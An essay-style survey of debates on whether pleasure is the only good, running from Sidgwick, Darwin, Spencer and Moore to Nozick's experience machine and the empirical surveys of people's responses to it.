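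Common opinion also resists the idea that pleasure is the only ultimate good, and Sidgwick suggests three reasons. The word "pleasure" makes people think of the coarser kinds, while he uses it for any feeling that a person, while having it, considers desirable simply as a feeling. People also confuse the view with selfishness, he thinks, and they sense that constantly aiming at happiness is a poor way to get it.

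Sidgwick's last argument is that nobody has offered a workable alternative. If truth and beauty are good in themselves, we need some way of deciding between them and of deciding how much pain is worth bearing for either. Sidgwick looked for a principle that would do this and found none that deserved serious consideration. This is a difficulty for value pluralists, but our need for a common standard is no evidence that all goods have one, and happiness may not provide it either. Sidgwick concedes that comparisons of pleasures are vague, that they change with the condition of the person making them, and that the exact comparability of pleasures is "an unverifiable assumption". Neither hedonists nor pluralists can say how one person's pleasure compares with another's. The hedonist still has the simpler task, because a pluralist has to compare pleasures and then weigh them against other goods.

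### What Sidgwick left to intuition

Even with a perfect measure, Ann could ask why Ben's evening should matter to her. Sidgwick criticised Mill's proof and concluded that utilitarianism needs a further principle, which he called Rational Benevolence. Under this principle, if my happiness is desirable, the equal happiness of any other person must be equally desirable. He thought that anyone who reflected carefully would see that this was true, and he did not derive it from anything else.

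He also found something self-evident in prudence, the concern for one's own good over a whole life. He looked for evidence that doing one's duty always brings one the greatest happiness, but he did not find that the law, public opinion and conscience ensure this in every case. So Ann may have a reason to seek her own happiness and a reason to seek everyone's when she can't do both.

The claim that only pleasure is good also rests on intuition, since Sidgwick's main argument for it is what he finds when he reflects "in a cool hour". He required a moral axiom to be clear and precise, really self-evident, consistent with other truths, and supported by an adequate consensus of experts. He denied that the ordinary rules about keeping promises and telling the truth were axioms because they failed these tests. His hedonism has trouble meeting the requirement of expert consensus, because he admits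 that several cultivated people habitually judge knowledge and art to be ends apart from the pleasure they give.

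## Survival as the standard of conduct, and Moore's objections to both views

Sidgwick relied on intuition to establish that pleasure is the only good. Three years before Sidgwick's book appeared, Charles Darwin had suggested a different standard in *The Descent of Man* (1871), which he drew from the natural history of conscience. He revised the passage for the second edition of 1874.

### Darwin's "general good"

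Darwin, in *The Descent of Man*, argues that any animal with strong social instincts would acquire a conscience once its intellect had developed about as far as ours. These instincts lead it to enjoy company, feel some sympathy with its fellows and help them. As its memory improves, it can compare its past acts, and it feels dissatisfied when it recalls that a lasting instinct gave way to one that was stronger at the time but did not last. Darwin's example is a swallow that abandons her young when the urge to migrate overcomes her. If she could picture them dying of cold and hunger in the north, she would feel agonies of remorse. Language then allows the members of a community to tell each other how they ought to act, and habit strengthens both the social instincts and obedience to the community's judgment.

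Utilitarians of the time made the greatest happiness their standard. Darwin thought that this misdescribed the purpose of the social instincts. He held that in the lower animals these instincts developed for the general good, and in the first edition he calls it absurd to say that they developed out of selfishness or for the happiness of the community. The second edition defines the general good as "the rearing of the greatest number of individuals in full vigour and health", with no faculty impaired, given the circumstances in which they live. Darwin has no doubt that human social instincts developed by nearly the same steps, so he considers it advisable, if practicable, to use one definition for both and to make the general good, rather than the general happiness, the standard of morality. He adds that this definition might need some limitation on account of political ethics, but he doesn't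 explain what the limitation would be.

Darwin counts the healthy individuals that a community rears, so his standard is not yet a reduction to inclusive fitness, which is measured by the copies of one organism's genes. Biologists did not have that concept until the 1960s. A childless nurse who saves the lives of a hundred unrelated infants does very well by Darwin's standard but does nothing for her inclusive fitness.

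Darwin says that welfare and happiness usually coincide, and that a contented tribe will flourish better than an unhappy one. But relieving a dying man's pain adds to the general happiness while doing little to help anyone rear vigorous children. Darwin also calls kindness to animals one of the noblest human virtues, and thinks it arose incidentally as people's sympathies became more tender. His own standard does not seem to explain why it is noble.

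Darwin's most famous example is also awkward for him. If people grew up under exactly the same conditions as hive-bees, he writes, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers, and mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters. Sidgwick objected in 1872 that a superior bee would want a milder solution. Darwin replied that many human societies practise infanticide, so he doubted it would be milder. The writer Frances Power Cobbe complained that the example reversed social duty, and Darwin answered that bees acquired their instincts for the good of the community.

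That answer is about the origin of morality. If the general good is also its standard, then these people's killings would actually be right, not just believed to be right, provided that they helped the community to rear more healthy members. Someone might accept this because life in a hive is very different from ours, but the idea of Sidgwick's superior bee seems to make sense, and she judges her community's instincts by something other than their usefulness to it.

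Darwin also doubted the assumption, made by most of the writers he had consulted, that pleasure or displeasure motivates every action. He argued that a man who tries without hesitation to rescue someone from a fire can hardly be feeling pleasure, and has no time to think about how dissatisfied he would be if he did nothing. Darwin also mentioned a caged squirrel that patted nuts it could not eat, as if to bury them, and a goose with clipped wings that set out on foot on a migration of probably more than a thousand miles. A hedonist could reply that restlessness drove the goose, and Darwin agreed that migratory birds are miserable when something stops them from leaving, but the squirrel is harder to explain that way.

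Happiness is still an important secondary guide to conduct in Darwin's account, because everyone wishes for it and people express their wishes to each other. He also thought that feelings developed because of what they lead animals to do. Social animals evolved to feel comfort in company because it induces them to live together, just as hunger and the pleasure of eating evolved to induce them to eat. Spencer used a similar idea to argue that nobody has to choose between happiness and survival.

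### Spencer's attempt to join the two standards

The English philosopher Herbert Spencer thought that moral rules were losing the authority of their supposed sacred origin and urgently needed a scientific basis. In *The Data of Ethics* (1879), he begins with conduct in general, which he defines as the adjustment of acts to ends. An infusorium, a microscopic animal, swims about at random until it meets food or something eats it, and ninety-nine in a hundred die within hours. More evolved animals adjust their acts to their ends better. As conduct evolves, it gives the animal a longer and fuller life, then does the same for its offspring, and finally helps other members of its society live fully too.

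Spencer then looks at how people use the word "good". A good jump achieves its purpose, and a good mother keeps her children healthy in body and mind. He concludes that the conduct people call good is the more evolved conduct.

But this assumes that life is worth living, which pessimists deny. Spencer claims that pessimists and optimists still agree about the test, since both assume that life is good only if it brings "a surplus of agreeable feeling". To persuade the reader, he asks whether we would still condemn assault if wounds felt pleasant and made people better able to work and enjoy themselves, or still praise nursing the sick if it always increased their pain.

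So far Spencer has two standards, more life and more pleasure. He uses natural selection to connect them:

1. Pleasure is a feeling that a creature tries to bring into consciousness and keep there, and pain is a feeling that it tries to get rid of.
2. If a creature sought the feelings that accompany harmful acts and avoided those that accompany beneficial acts, it would soon die.
3. So in the species that survive, agreeable feelings must on average accompany acts that preserve life, and disagreeable feelings must accompany acts that destroy it.

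There are obvious exceptions, such as the drunkard who enjoys what harms him and the tired worker who benefits from carrying on. Spencer replies that immediate pleasures must sometimes give way to remote ones, and that any remaining mismatch between pleasure and benefit is temporary. Human feelings developed among small wandering tribes constantly at war with their neighbours, and they have not yet adapted to a settled life of production and trade. Hunger and cold still guide us fairly well, but our emotions are badly suited to this life. He expects human nature to adapt until the moral life and the pleasant life are the same.

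He also believed pleasure directly improves health. People with poor digestion, he says, can eat a large and varied dinner in cheerful company without suffering for it. He cites an experiment by the French physiologist Claude Bernard, who arranged for a dog's bile to drain outside its body. The bile flowed normally while Bernard petted the dog and stopped when he spoke to it angrily.

Spencer's argument from selection works well for burns, suffocation and hunger, and researchers still model pleasure as a signal of this kind. But the argument shows only that pleasure goes with life-preserving activities on average, so many pleasures may do nothing to preserve life. It also defines pleasure as whatever a creature seeks, so it shows that surviving creatures tend to seek what is good for them, but not that they do so because it feels good. Darwin doubted that the squirrel acts for this reason.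 Finally, Spencer's prediction about the future requires social conditions to stay the same long enough for feelings to adapt to them. His own account of the past, in which conditions kept changing, gives little reason to expect this.

Even if pleasure and survival always went together, we could still ask which of them made conduct good. The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore pressed Spencer on this in *Naturalistic Ethics*, the second chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903). Spencer writes as though conduct is better whenever it produces more life and life is pleasant on balance. Moore points out that a hedonist cannot accept this. Suppose one policy leads to 1,000 years of life, shared among several people, with one unit of pleasure in each year, and another leads to 200 years with ten units in each. The first produces five times as much life but half as much pleasure, so a hedonist has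 to choose the second. If more life is always better as long as it is pleasant on balance, then pleasure is not the only good.

Moore thinks that Spencer was mainly a hedonist who saw the direction of evolution as the best guide to what brings pleasure. But he finds Spencer's proof of hedonism inadequate, because the reversed cases show at most that pleasure is good and pain is bad as far as they go, not that nothing else is good.

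### Health, struggle and the life worth preserving

Leslie Stephen, an English critic and historian of ideas, stayed closer to Darwin. In *The Science of Ethics* (1882) he compared society to an organism and argued that moral rules state what it needs to be healthy. On this view, honesty is a virtue because a society is weaker when its members cannot trust each other. This seemed to avoid Bentham's task of adding up pleasures and pains, since a doctor can often tell that a body is failing without knowing how pleasant or unpleasant it feels. But we know what a healthy human body is like partly because we have seen many and know what people want to do with them. It is much less clear what makes a society healthy, apart from its tendency to last, and some cruel societies have lasted for centuries.

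Sidgwick replied that preservation matters only if the life preserved is worth having. If human life contained more misery than its goods could make up for, anything that prolonged it would be bad. Spencer had already conceded this by making the value of life depend on a surplus of agreeable feeling. The reply seems to defeat survival as the only standard of worth, unless one accepts that a society in permanent torment should go on for as long as possible. Sidgwick was a hedonist, but his reply does not establish hedonism, because a pluralist can accept it and say that love or knowledge helps to make a life worth having.

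The biologist T. H. Huxley, Darwin's best-known defender, attacked the appeal to evolution on different grounds in his 1893 lecture *Evolution and Ethics*. He called the struggle for existence part of the "cosmic process" and argued that societies make ethical progress by combating this process rather than imitating it. The struggle rewards those who push others aside, while ethics requires people to restrain themselves and help those who would otherwise die. Huxley granted that our moral feelings evolved, but observed that our immoral feelings did too, so a thief follows nature just as much as a philanthropist does.

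Huxley also warned that "fittest" suggests "best". He noted that if the northern hemisphere cooled enough, the fittest organisms there might be lichens and microscopic algae. Moore also used the example of a cooling earth, and added that "survival of the fittest" means only the survival of those fittest to survive.

Huxley's contrast between nature and ethics is probably too sharp. Darwin had argued that communities with many sympathetic members would flourish best and rear the most offspring. If he was right, selection sometimes favours the restraint Huxley praised, though this does not affect Huxley's point about the thief.

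### Moore's open question

Moore thought that hedonists and evolutionists had often made the same mistake of identifying goodness with some other property that good things have. He called this the "naturalistic fallacy". In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of *Principia Ethica*, he compares goodness to the colour yellow. A physicist can describe the light vibrations that make people see yellow, but those vibrations are not what people mean by the word. Similarly, every good thing might also be pleasant, or might help a species to survive, without either property being the same as goodness.

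Moore's test for a definition of "good" is now called the open-question argument. If "good" means "pleasant", then anyone who says that pleasure is good is saying only that pleasure is pleasant, and anyone who asks whether a certain pleasure is good is asking whether it is pleasant. But the two questions seem different. A man who enjoys gossip knows that it is pleasant, and he can still ask whether enjoying it is good.

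The same objection applies to defining "good" as "more evolved". Even if we establish that peaceful trade is a later and more evolved form of conduct than raiding, we can still ask whether it is better. Someone who doubts that it is better has not misunderstood the word "evolved".

Moore also considers a more complicated definition, on which the good is what we desire to desire. He asks whether it is good to desire to desire a particular thing. The question is intelligible and seems quite different from asking whether we desire to desire to desire to desire it.

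Moore also objects to defending a theory of good by definition. He imagines one man who says that a triangle is a circle and another who says that it is a straight line. The second man argues that he is right because a straight line is not a circle, but this proves only that they cannot both be right. Similarly, if the hedonist defines "good" as "pleasant" and the evolutionist defines it as "more evolved", proving that evolved conduct is often unpleasant does not show which of them is right about what is good.

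The open-question argument does not refute evaluative hedonism, and Moore did not think it did. Pleasure can be good, or even the only good, although "pleasure" and "good" mean different things, just as an orange can be yellow although "orange" and "yellow" mean different things. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005), Sidgwick had briefly used a form of the argument against Bentham and Spencer, and he remained a hedonist. If the argument works, neither hedonists nor evolutionists can prove their view by definition. Moore also thought that naturalistic definitions had encouraged people to believe in a single good, because people who identify goodness with a natural property usually pick a simple one, such as pleasure.

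### Can goodness be pleasure under another name?

The standard reply to Moore is that two words can differ in meaning and still refer to the same property. "Water" and "H2O" have different meanings, and chemists needed experiments to discover that water is H2O. Someone who knows no chemistry can ask whether the liquid in a glass is H2O, and the question will seem open to him even though the answer is yes. So being good could be the same as being pleasant even if thinking about the two words would never reveal it.

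The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two answers to this. The British philosopher Derek Parfit argued that the idea of water has a gap, because it is the idea of whatever explains the behaviour of the stuff in rivers and lakes. The discovery that water is H2O filled that gap. Parfit found no such gap in the idea of goodness.

The second answer comes from Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons, who imagine two worlds in which different properties explain what people call good. If "good" worked as "water" does, it would refer to a different property in each world. A speaker from one world who called an act good would not contradict a speaker from the other who denied that it was good. But they would seem to disagree.

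Other critics have said that Moore assumes what he needs to prove. If "good" means "pleasant", then "pleasure is good" is a tautology, however informative it sounds. A correct analysis can surprise us because we can use a concept competently without being able to state its content. The British philosopher W. D. Ross replied, plausibly, that when we accept a correct analysis of a concept, we usually come to see that it only spells out what we meant all along. This doesn't happen with "pleasure is good", even for people convinced that pleasure is the only good.

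Philosophers still disagree about the open-question argument. The comparison with water leaves open the possibility that goodness is pleasantness, but also the possibility that goodness is a tendency to promote survival. Chemists had evidence that water is H2O and not some other compound. A hedonist needs a comparable reason to identify goodness with pleasure, and the comparison with water does not provide one.

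### Two worlds that nobody sees

To show that pleasure is not the only good, Moore had to argue about particular goods. In his chapter on hedonism, he begins with Sidgwick's claim that nobody would think it rational to produce beauty that no one could ever contemplate. Moore asks us to imagine the most beautiful world we can, with mountains, rivers, sunsets and stars in perfect proportion, and then the ugliest, a heap of filth. No human being has ever lived, or ever could live, in either world. He thinks it is still better for the beautiful world to exist, and that we would have a duty to produce it if we could do nothing better.

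Moore admits that such a choice is very unlikely, and that in any real choice some effects on conscious beings would matter more than mere beauty. But a single case in which beauty makes a difference without affecting anyone's feelings would be enough to show that Sidgwick's principle is false.

The reader has to picture both worlds to compare them, and picturing one is pleasant while picturing the other is disgusting. Moore tells us to leave out all observers, but we may be unable to ignore our own reaction, which weakens the example. Moore himself became less confident. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he allowed later in *Principia Ethica* that beauty on its own might have no value, and in *Ethics* (1912) he held, as Sidgwick had, that every intrinsic good involves some state of consciousness.

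### Pleasure without awareness

Moore's next argument comes from Plato's *Philebus*, in which Socrates asks whether anyone would want a life full of the greatest pleasures without memory, knowledge or any awareness of enjoying them. Moore expects us to agree that such a life would be worth very little. If so, we value at least the consciousness of pleasure rather than pleasure by itself, and a theory on which pleasure is the only good leaves out something that matters.

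A hedonist can answer that pleasure cannot go unnoticed. On Sidgwick's definition, a feeling is a pleasure only if the person having it considers it desirable, which requires being aware of it. Moore's argument therefore works only against hedonists who think pleasure can exist without awareness of it.

Moore then tests whether consciousness of pleasure is the only good, using what he calls the method of isolation, in which he imagines a universe that contains only the thing in question. A universe of minds that felt intense pleasure, but were aware of no other people, beauty or facts, seems to him less good than one in which people also loved each other and enjoyed beautiful things. He also denies that a life of intensely pleasant illusions would be the best life. Someone who judges these cases differently has no reason to give up hedonism.

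### Wholes worth more than their parts

Moore has a stronger answer to one of Sidgwick's inferences. Sidgwick thought that a world without consciousness, and more specifically without pleasure, would have no value, and he concluded that pleasure must be the only ultimate good. Moore replies that pleasure could be necessary for any value without being the only thing that adds to it. He calls this the principle of organic unities. If one thing has the value a on its own and another has the value b, the two together can have an extra value c that belongs to the whole. The total is then

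a + b + c

Suppose a woman enjoys looking at a beautiful painting. Her enjoyment would be worth 2 if she were only imagining the painting, and the painting would be worth 0 if nobody saw it. If enjoying a painting that really exists adds another 5, the total is 7. Without her enjoyment, the value falls to 0, as Sidgwick would predict. But her pleasure by itself accounts for only 2 of the 7.

This shows that Sidgwick's conclusion doesn't follow from his premise, even if nothing is good without pleasure. It doesn't prove that there is any extra value, because a hedonist can say that c is always zero. Yudkowsky makes a claim with the same structure when he says that a discovery has its full value only if it is real and someone takes joy in it.

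According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Moore also thought that c could be negative, and that enjoying another person's pain was an evil. Hedonists usually reply that the victim's pain outweighs the enjoyment. But suppose a cruel man mistakenly believes he has hurt someone and enjoys the thought, and nobody else ever finds out. There is no victim's pain to outweigh his enjoyment, so a hedonist has to say that it makes the world a little better. Many people find this hard to believe, though a hedonist may suspect they are thinking of what such a man would do next.

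### Several goods and no scale

Moore concluded that many things are good in themselves. He thought the love of other people and the enjoyment of beauty were by far the most valuable. He thought pleasure had little or no value on its own, but that pain was a very great evil. In *Principia Ethica*, he held that knowledge has little value except as part of something larger, such as the appreciation of a beautiful object that really exists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he never found intrinsic value in achievement.

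Ross gave a different list in *The Right and the Good* (1930): virtue, knowledge, pleasure, and the distribution of pleasure and pain according to what people deserve. He argued for most of these by comparing cases that differ in only one respect. He thought nearly everyone would judge a world of virtuous people to be better than a world of vicious people if both contained equal amounts of pleasure.

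In his textbook *Ethics*, the American philosopher William Frankena later compiled a much longer list of things people have considered good in themselves. It starts with life, consciousness and activity, and also includes health, pleasure, happiness, truth, knowledge, beauty, virtue, love, friendship, justice, power, achievement, freedom, peace, adventure and a good reputation. Life and health, which are close to what Darwin wanted to maximise, and pleasure, which Bentham wanted to maximise, are only three of the many goods on the list.

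A list like this matches what people say they value much better than either reduction does, but it gives no rule for weighing one good against another. In the version of the trumpet example where the noise bothers Ben more, the balance of pleasure is −1, so Ann should not play if only pleasure counts. A pluralist might think becoming a good musician is valuable apart from any pleasure it brings. Ann should then play if this evening's practice contributes 2 units of that value, but not if it contributes half a unit. Frankena's list gives her no way to find out which figure is right.

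Sidgwick had used the lack of a rule as an argument for hedonism. Moore answered, in a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that it is not the business of philosophy to search for unity and system "at the expense of truth". Moore may be right, but his answer doesn't help Ann with the question of the trumpet.

In *Principia Ethica* Moore played down the practical problem by claiming that the same general rules, such as keeping promises and not killing, would be best on any commonly accepted view of what is good. If that were true, people would rarely need to compare pleasure with beauty or knowledge to decide what to do. By 1912 he doubted that pleasure always goes together with the other things he considered good. A rule against killing also does little to help a city council choose between a concert hall and a clinic.

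Ross also proposed a partial ranking. He thought it likely that virtue belongs to a higher order of value than pleasure, so that no amount of pleasure could equal any amount of virtue. This settles some conflicts, but it implies that making one person very slightly more honest would be worth more than any quantity of innocent enjoyment for everybody else. A pluralist who rejects that implication has to accept that enough pleasure can outweigh some amount of virtue, and Ross did not say how much would be enough.

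## The experience machine and the experiments on it, 1954 to the present

Sidgwick and Moore tested hedonism by imagining pleasure without the things that usually come with it. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner, at McGill University, seemed to have produced pleasure of that kind in a laboratory. They implanted electrodes in rats' brains and let each rat switch on a weak current by pressing a lever. Rats with an electrode in the septal area, deep in the forebrain, pressed the lever hundreds of times an hour although they got no food or water, and they soon stopped when the experimenters turned the current off. Olds later wrote of "pleasure centers" in the brain.

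J. J. C. Smart, a utilitarian with hedonist sympathies, asked in *An Outline of a System of Utilitarian Ethics* (1961) what we should think of a person who spends his time pressing such buttons. Smart agreed that this electrode operator would be contented but doubted that we would call him happy, because he thought that calling someone happy partly expresses approval of his kind of contentment, and most of us don't want to become electrode operators. If Smart is right, two people can agree about every pleasure in the operator's life and still disagree about whether he is happy. "Happiness" would then mean more than pleasure, but this would not settle whether the operator lives well.

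An animal that works hard for something may not be enjoying it either. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge judges what rats enjoy from their facial reactions. Rats lick their lips when they taste sugar and gape when they taste something bitter, much as human babies do. In 1991 he and Elliot Valenstein electrically stimulated the hypothalamus of rats at places where the current makes them eat greedily. If the current made food more enjoyable, the rats should have licked their lips more at the taste of sugar. They did not, and if anything they showed more disgust. Berridge concluded that the current increased "wanting" without increasing "liking". Conversely, rats that have lost almost all their dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, will starve next to food but still lick their lips when someone puts sugar in their mouths.

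Berridge came to think that much of the brain stimulation that animals and people work for makes them want more of it without giving them pleasure. So Olds and Milner's rats may have been more like compulsive gamblers than like people in bliss. This is a problem for Spencer's definition of pleasure as whatever feeling a creature seeks. It also suggests that something other than pleasure can motivate an animal, although a motivational hedonist could limit hedonism to what people want after thinking about it.

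Some researchers, including Berridge, believe that liking can occur without awareness too. *Can they Feel?*, an article on brain-injured patients who are aware but cannot show it, explains why such liking fits badly with hedonism. Hedonists think pleasure is good because of how it feels, and it is unclear how anyone could enjoy a pleasure he doesn't feel. Unconscious liking might still benefit a person indirectly, by influencing what he does.

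### Nozick's machine

The American philosopher Robert Nozick avoided these doubts about brain stimulation by stipulating which experiences it would produce. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagines a machine that gives you any experience you like. You might seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend while you float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. Every two years you come out briefly to choose your experiences for the next two. Inside, you believe that everything is really happening. Other people can plug in too, so nobody needs you to stay outside and help them.

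Nozick expected most readers to refuse, and he suggested three reasons:

1. We want to do certain things, and not just to have the experience of doing them.
2. We want to be a certain sort of person. In a passage quoted in *Happiness, Psychology, and Degrees of Realism*, Nozick calls someone who has long floated in the tank "an indeterminate blob", who is neither courageous nor kind nor witty, and he describes plugging in as "a kind of suicide".
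3. The machine limits us to a world that human beings have made up, and we may want contact with something deeper.

Whether the second reason holds depends on how the machine works. If a woman in the tank thinks she sees a burning house and decides to run in after a child, she seems brave, even though neither is real. She is a blob only if the machine also makes her decisions.

Nozick then imagined a machine that would turn us into any sort of person we wanted to be, and another that would produce any result we wanted in the world. He thought we would refuse to let these machines take over our lives too, and suggested that we want to live our own lives in contact with reality.

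Nozick revised the story in *The Examined Life* (1989). According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, the choice in this version is for the rest of your life, and friendly, trustworthy beings from another galaxy provide the machines. A random device can supply uncertainty for those who want it. Some philosophers still worry about what the machine does to its user's memory. Christopher Belshaw points out that if you know you are nothing special, you will find it odd to be suddenly rushing up mountains and writing as well as Proust. The machine would have to alter your mind a great deal to make this convincing, and perhaps the person who enjoyed it would no longer be you. According to the encyclopedia, however, Nozick's story implicitly guarantees that you survive.

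### Would refuse, or would be right to refuse

Weijers and Unger (2017), in *Deconstructive Replication*, set out the usual argument roughly as follows:

1. A life in the machine contains more happiness than a normal life.
2. If happiness is all that really matters, the vast majority of people would choose the machine.
3. The vast majority of reasonable people would not choose it.
4. So happiness is not all that really matters.

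"Matters" here may mean what people care about or what is worth caring about, and the argument is much stronger on the first reading. If people ultimately wanted only their own pleasure, and believed that the machine would give them the most, we would expect them to plug in. Their refusal is evidence against motivational hedonism.

People's refusal to enter the experience machine is not conclusive evidence that they value something besides happiness. People put off going to the dentist even when they know they will be better off for going. Similarly, they might refuse the machine because the thought of getting into it upsets them now. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Matthew Silverstein goes further and argues that the desire for pleasure shapes all our other desires, including the desire to stay in touch with reality. But even if the desire for reality grew out of a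 desire for pleasure, a person may now want reality for its own sake.

On the second reading, the argument is about evaluative hedonism, and more exactly about whether pleasure is the only thing that is good for the person who has it. Here the second premise is false as it stands, because people can want things that aren't worth wanting and miss things that are. Many people want to be rich, but it doesn't follow that someone who doesn't care about money is making a mistake. The encyclopedia therefore recommends treating the argument as an inference to the best explanation:

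1. Most reasonable people would refuse the machine, although it offers more pleasure.
2. The best explanation is that contact with reality matters to them for its own sake.
3. The best explanation of its mattering to so many people is that it really is good in itself for a person.
4. So pleasure is not the only thing that is good in itself for a person.

The third step uses what people desire as evidence of what is good, so a hedonist who relies on Mill's proof can hardly object to it. Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Freebie Problem*, attack the first two steps instead. They say that most people don't refuse when the story has no distractions, and that people refuse the original offer for some reason other than a concern for reality.

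The question is only about what is good for the person who plugs in. A hedonistic utilitarian could think the machine would be best for her and still have a duty to stay out. For example, staying out might let her persuade two other people to plug in, which would bring about two blissful lives instead of one.

### Asking people

For decades philosophers relied mainly on their own reactions and those of their students. According to the encyclopedia, Dan Weijers, a philosopher in New Zealand, listed twenty-eight writers who treated the machine as a refutation of hedonism, and he did not claim that the list was complete. He then tested how people respond to the machine.

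In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) surveyed students in four first-year university classes, two in marketing and two in philosophy. Of the 79 students who read Nozick's 1974 story, 66 (84%) preferred reality, and he asked them all to explain their choice. The encyclopedia reports that about 34% of those who refused the machine gave reasons that the story rules out, such as a fear that the machine would break down or fail to make them happy. Another 10% seemed to imagine things that Nozick had not included, and 9% said that coming out every two years would be depressing.

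According to the encyclopedia, Weijers was too strict with some of the 10%. He set aside students who found the machine "scary or unnatural", but its artificiality is one of the main reasons Nozick gave for refusing. Even if Weijers was right about all of them, misreading does not explain most of the refusals. If both the 34% and the 10% are excluded and every student who accepted is kept, roughly 37 of the remaining 50 students refused.

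Other students may have had a reason they didn't mention or weren't aware of, which is that the machine would take away the life they already had.

### Already inside the machine

In 1994 the legal scholar Adam Kolber suggested asking people whether they would leave an experience machine they were already in. De Brigard put this question to students in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?* (2010). In the wording reproduced in the McConnell Center's *A Response to Experience Machine* (2022), someone tells you that you have been living by mistake in a machine meant for someone else, and that you can either stay and forget the conversation or go back to your real life.

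De Brigard gave groups of 24 students different descriptions of their real life outside the machine. When that life was as a prisoner in a maximum security prison, only 3 of the 24 wanted to go back to it. When it was as a multimillionaire artist living in Monaco, half did. A third version didn't describe life outside. Weijers (2018) reports in his slides, *Experience Machine Experiments*, that De Brigard also tried a fourth version, in which life outside was not at all like the one the students knew, and 59% chose to stay in the machine.

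De Brigard explained the results by status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. People who cared above all about reality should want to leave the machine, and people who cared only about pleasure should at least want to leave it for the life in Monaco. But half of the participants offered that life turned it down, although it sounded both more real and more pleasant than the one they had.

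The experiment is weaker evidence than its reputation suggests. The Monaco group had only 24 students, so its even split is compatible with anything from about 30% to 70% of such students wanting to stay. The encyclopedia gives 13% as the share who choose reality in the reversed case in general, but that figure comes from the prison version. Hardly anyone wants to go to prison, so that version provides little evidence of how much people value reality when the alternatives are similar.

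Studies outside philosophy provide good evidence of status quo bias. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, describes an experiment in which students filled out a survey and randomly received either a mug or a chocolate bar. They could then easily swap one for the other, but only about 10% did. In a study of electricity customers, one group had a reliable and expensive service, and the other had a cheaper and less reliable one. When researchers offered them six combinations of price and reliability, 60% of one group and 58% of the other preferred the one they already had. Only 6% of each group wanted what the other group had.

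Weijers also wrote a reversed case. You leave your family for a weekend to attend a conference on the experience machine, and are told there that you are in one. You take a pill that brings you out, and find the real world similar but a little duller. Nearly all your friends and family are in machines or don't exist. Your father is there, but he isn't really the man you know as Dad. You can stay, or take another pill and go back with no memory of any of this. In Weijers's experience, far more people choose the machine in this story than in Nozick's.

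In this story, leaving the machine means losing your family, so attachment to them could explain the choice to stay just as well as a general dislike of change could. Another problem, which Rowland (2017) points out in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, following Weijers, is that reversed cases keep status quo bias and only make it favour the machine instead of reality.

### Choosing for Boris

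Weijers tried to write a version in which neither choice would preserve the status quo. In it, a stranger called Boris has just learned that he has spent half his life in reality and half in an experience machine, without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose one or the other for the rest of his life, and he will not remember choosing. Weijers asks readers to assume that the machine works perfectly, ignore the effects on Boris's family and on society, and say which choice is best for Boris himself.

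Weijers gave different classmates different stories, so that he could see how much each change mattered. The middle figures in this table come from adding up the differences that he gives in his 2018 slides:

| Story | Share choosing the machine |
| --- | --- |
| Nozick's original, for yourself | 16% |
| A rewritten offer, with fewer distractions, for yourself | about 32% |
| The same offer, made to a stranger | about 44% |
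| A stranger who has already lived half his life in a machine | about 55% |

The share more than tripled, although every story offered more pleasure in exchange for less reality. (Rowland says that 54.5% of the last story's 82 readers chose the machine, but no whole number of people is 54.5% of 82. Weijers reports 77 readers, which fits, since 42 out of 77 is 54.5%.) With so few people, 55% is not clearly different from half. Weijers concluded only that the last story gives no strong evidence for or against hedonism.

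In an earlier test, 75 of 124 students (60%) thought Boris should choose the machine. That version said people in the machine still made autonomous decisions, while the later one said only that it felt as if they did.

It is debatable whether people judge better for strangers than for themselves. They may be less afraid of change when choosing for a stranger, as Weijers hopes, but they may also think less about things that would matter a good deal to the stranger, because they won't have to live with the consequences.

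### Pills and philosophers

The experience machine, a tank with electrodes, is a frightening way to become happier. In *Nozick's experience machine*, Hindriks and Douven (2018) compared it with pills, including an "experience pill" that produces pleasant experiences and another that makes a person function better in general. According to the encyclopedia, 29% of their respondents accepted a short version of the machine and 53% accepted the experience pill.

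This could be because pills are more familiar than tanks. But the experience pill also leaves people in the real world, seeing what is there and talking to real friends, and changes only how they feel about it. We should therefore expect the higher figure if contact with reality matters to people. Wanting that contact does not explain why almost half of them refused the pill too. The encyclopedia suggests that they may want their feelings to suit their circumstances. For example, a man who took the pill on the day of his wife's funeral would feel wonderful even though he knew she was dead.

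In 2018, Guido Löhr tested whether philosophers are better than other people at following the rules of a thought experiment. He gave several versions of the experience machine to philosophers and to people without philosophical training. The encyclopedia reports that the philosophers' answers were only slightly more consistent across versions. Among those who chose reality, 46% of the philosophers and 39% of the others gave reasons that ignored the story's rules or added something to it. One philosopher wrote that his girlfriend would be sad, and another wrote of being unable to ignore a husband and son.

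These may be excellent reasons for refusing a real machine, but they are irrelevant to whether the machine would be good for the person inside it, which was the question. Löhr's results make it hard to dismiss the student surveys by arguing that experts would have answered differently.

### When the machine offers no extra happiness

Rowland thinks that hedonists have drawn the wrong conclusion from Boris's case. People who choose the machine for him may value reality but think that the much greater pleasure he would have there matters more, so their choice does not commit them to the view that only pleasure is good.

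Suppose the rest of Boris's life would contain 10 units of pleasure in the machine and 4 in reality, and that living in reality is worth 3 units on its own. The machine gives him 10 units of value and reality gives him 7, so he should choose the machine. If he would have 10 units of pleasure in either, reality gives him 13 and he should choose it. De Brigard's results fit this pattern too, since far more people were willing to leave the machine for Monaco than for prison.

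To test the idea, Rowland rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way and recruited 81 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Seventy-three of them (90%) said Boris should choose the real life. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven either seemed to have ticked the wrong box or thought life in the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

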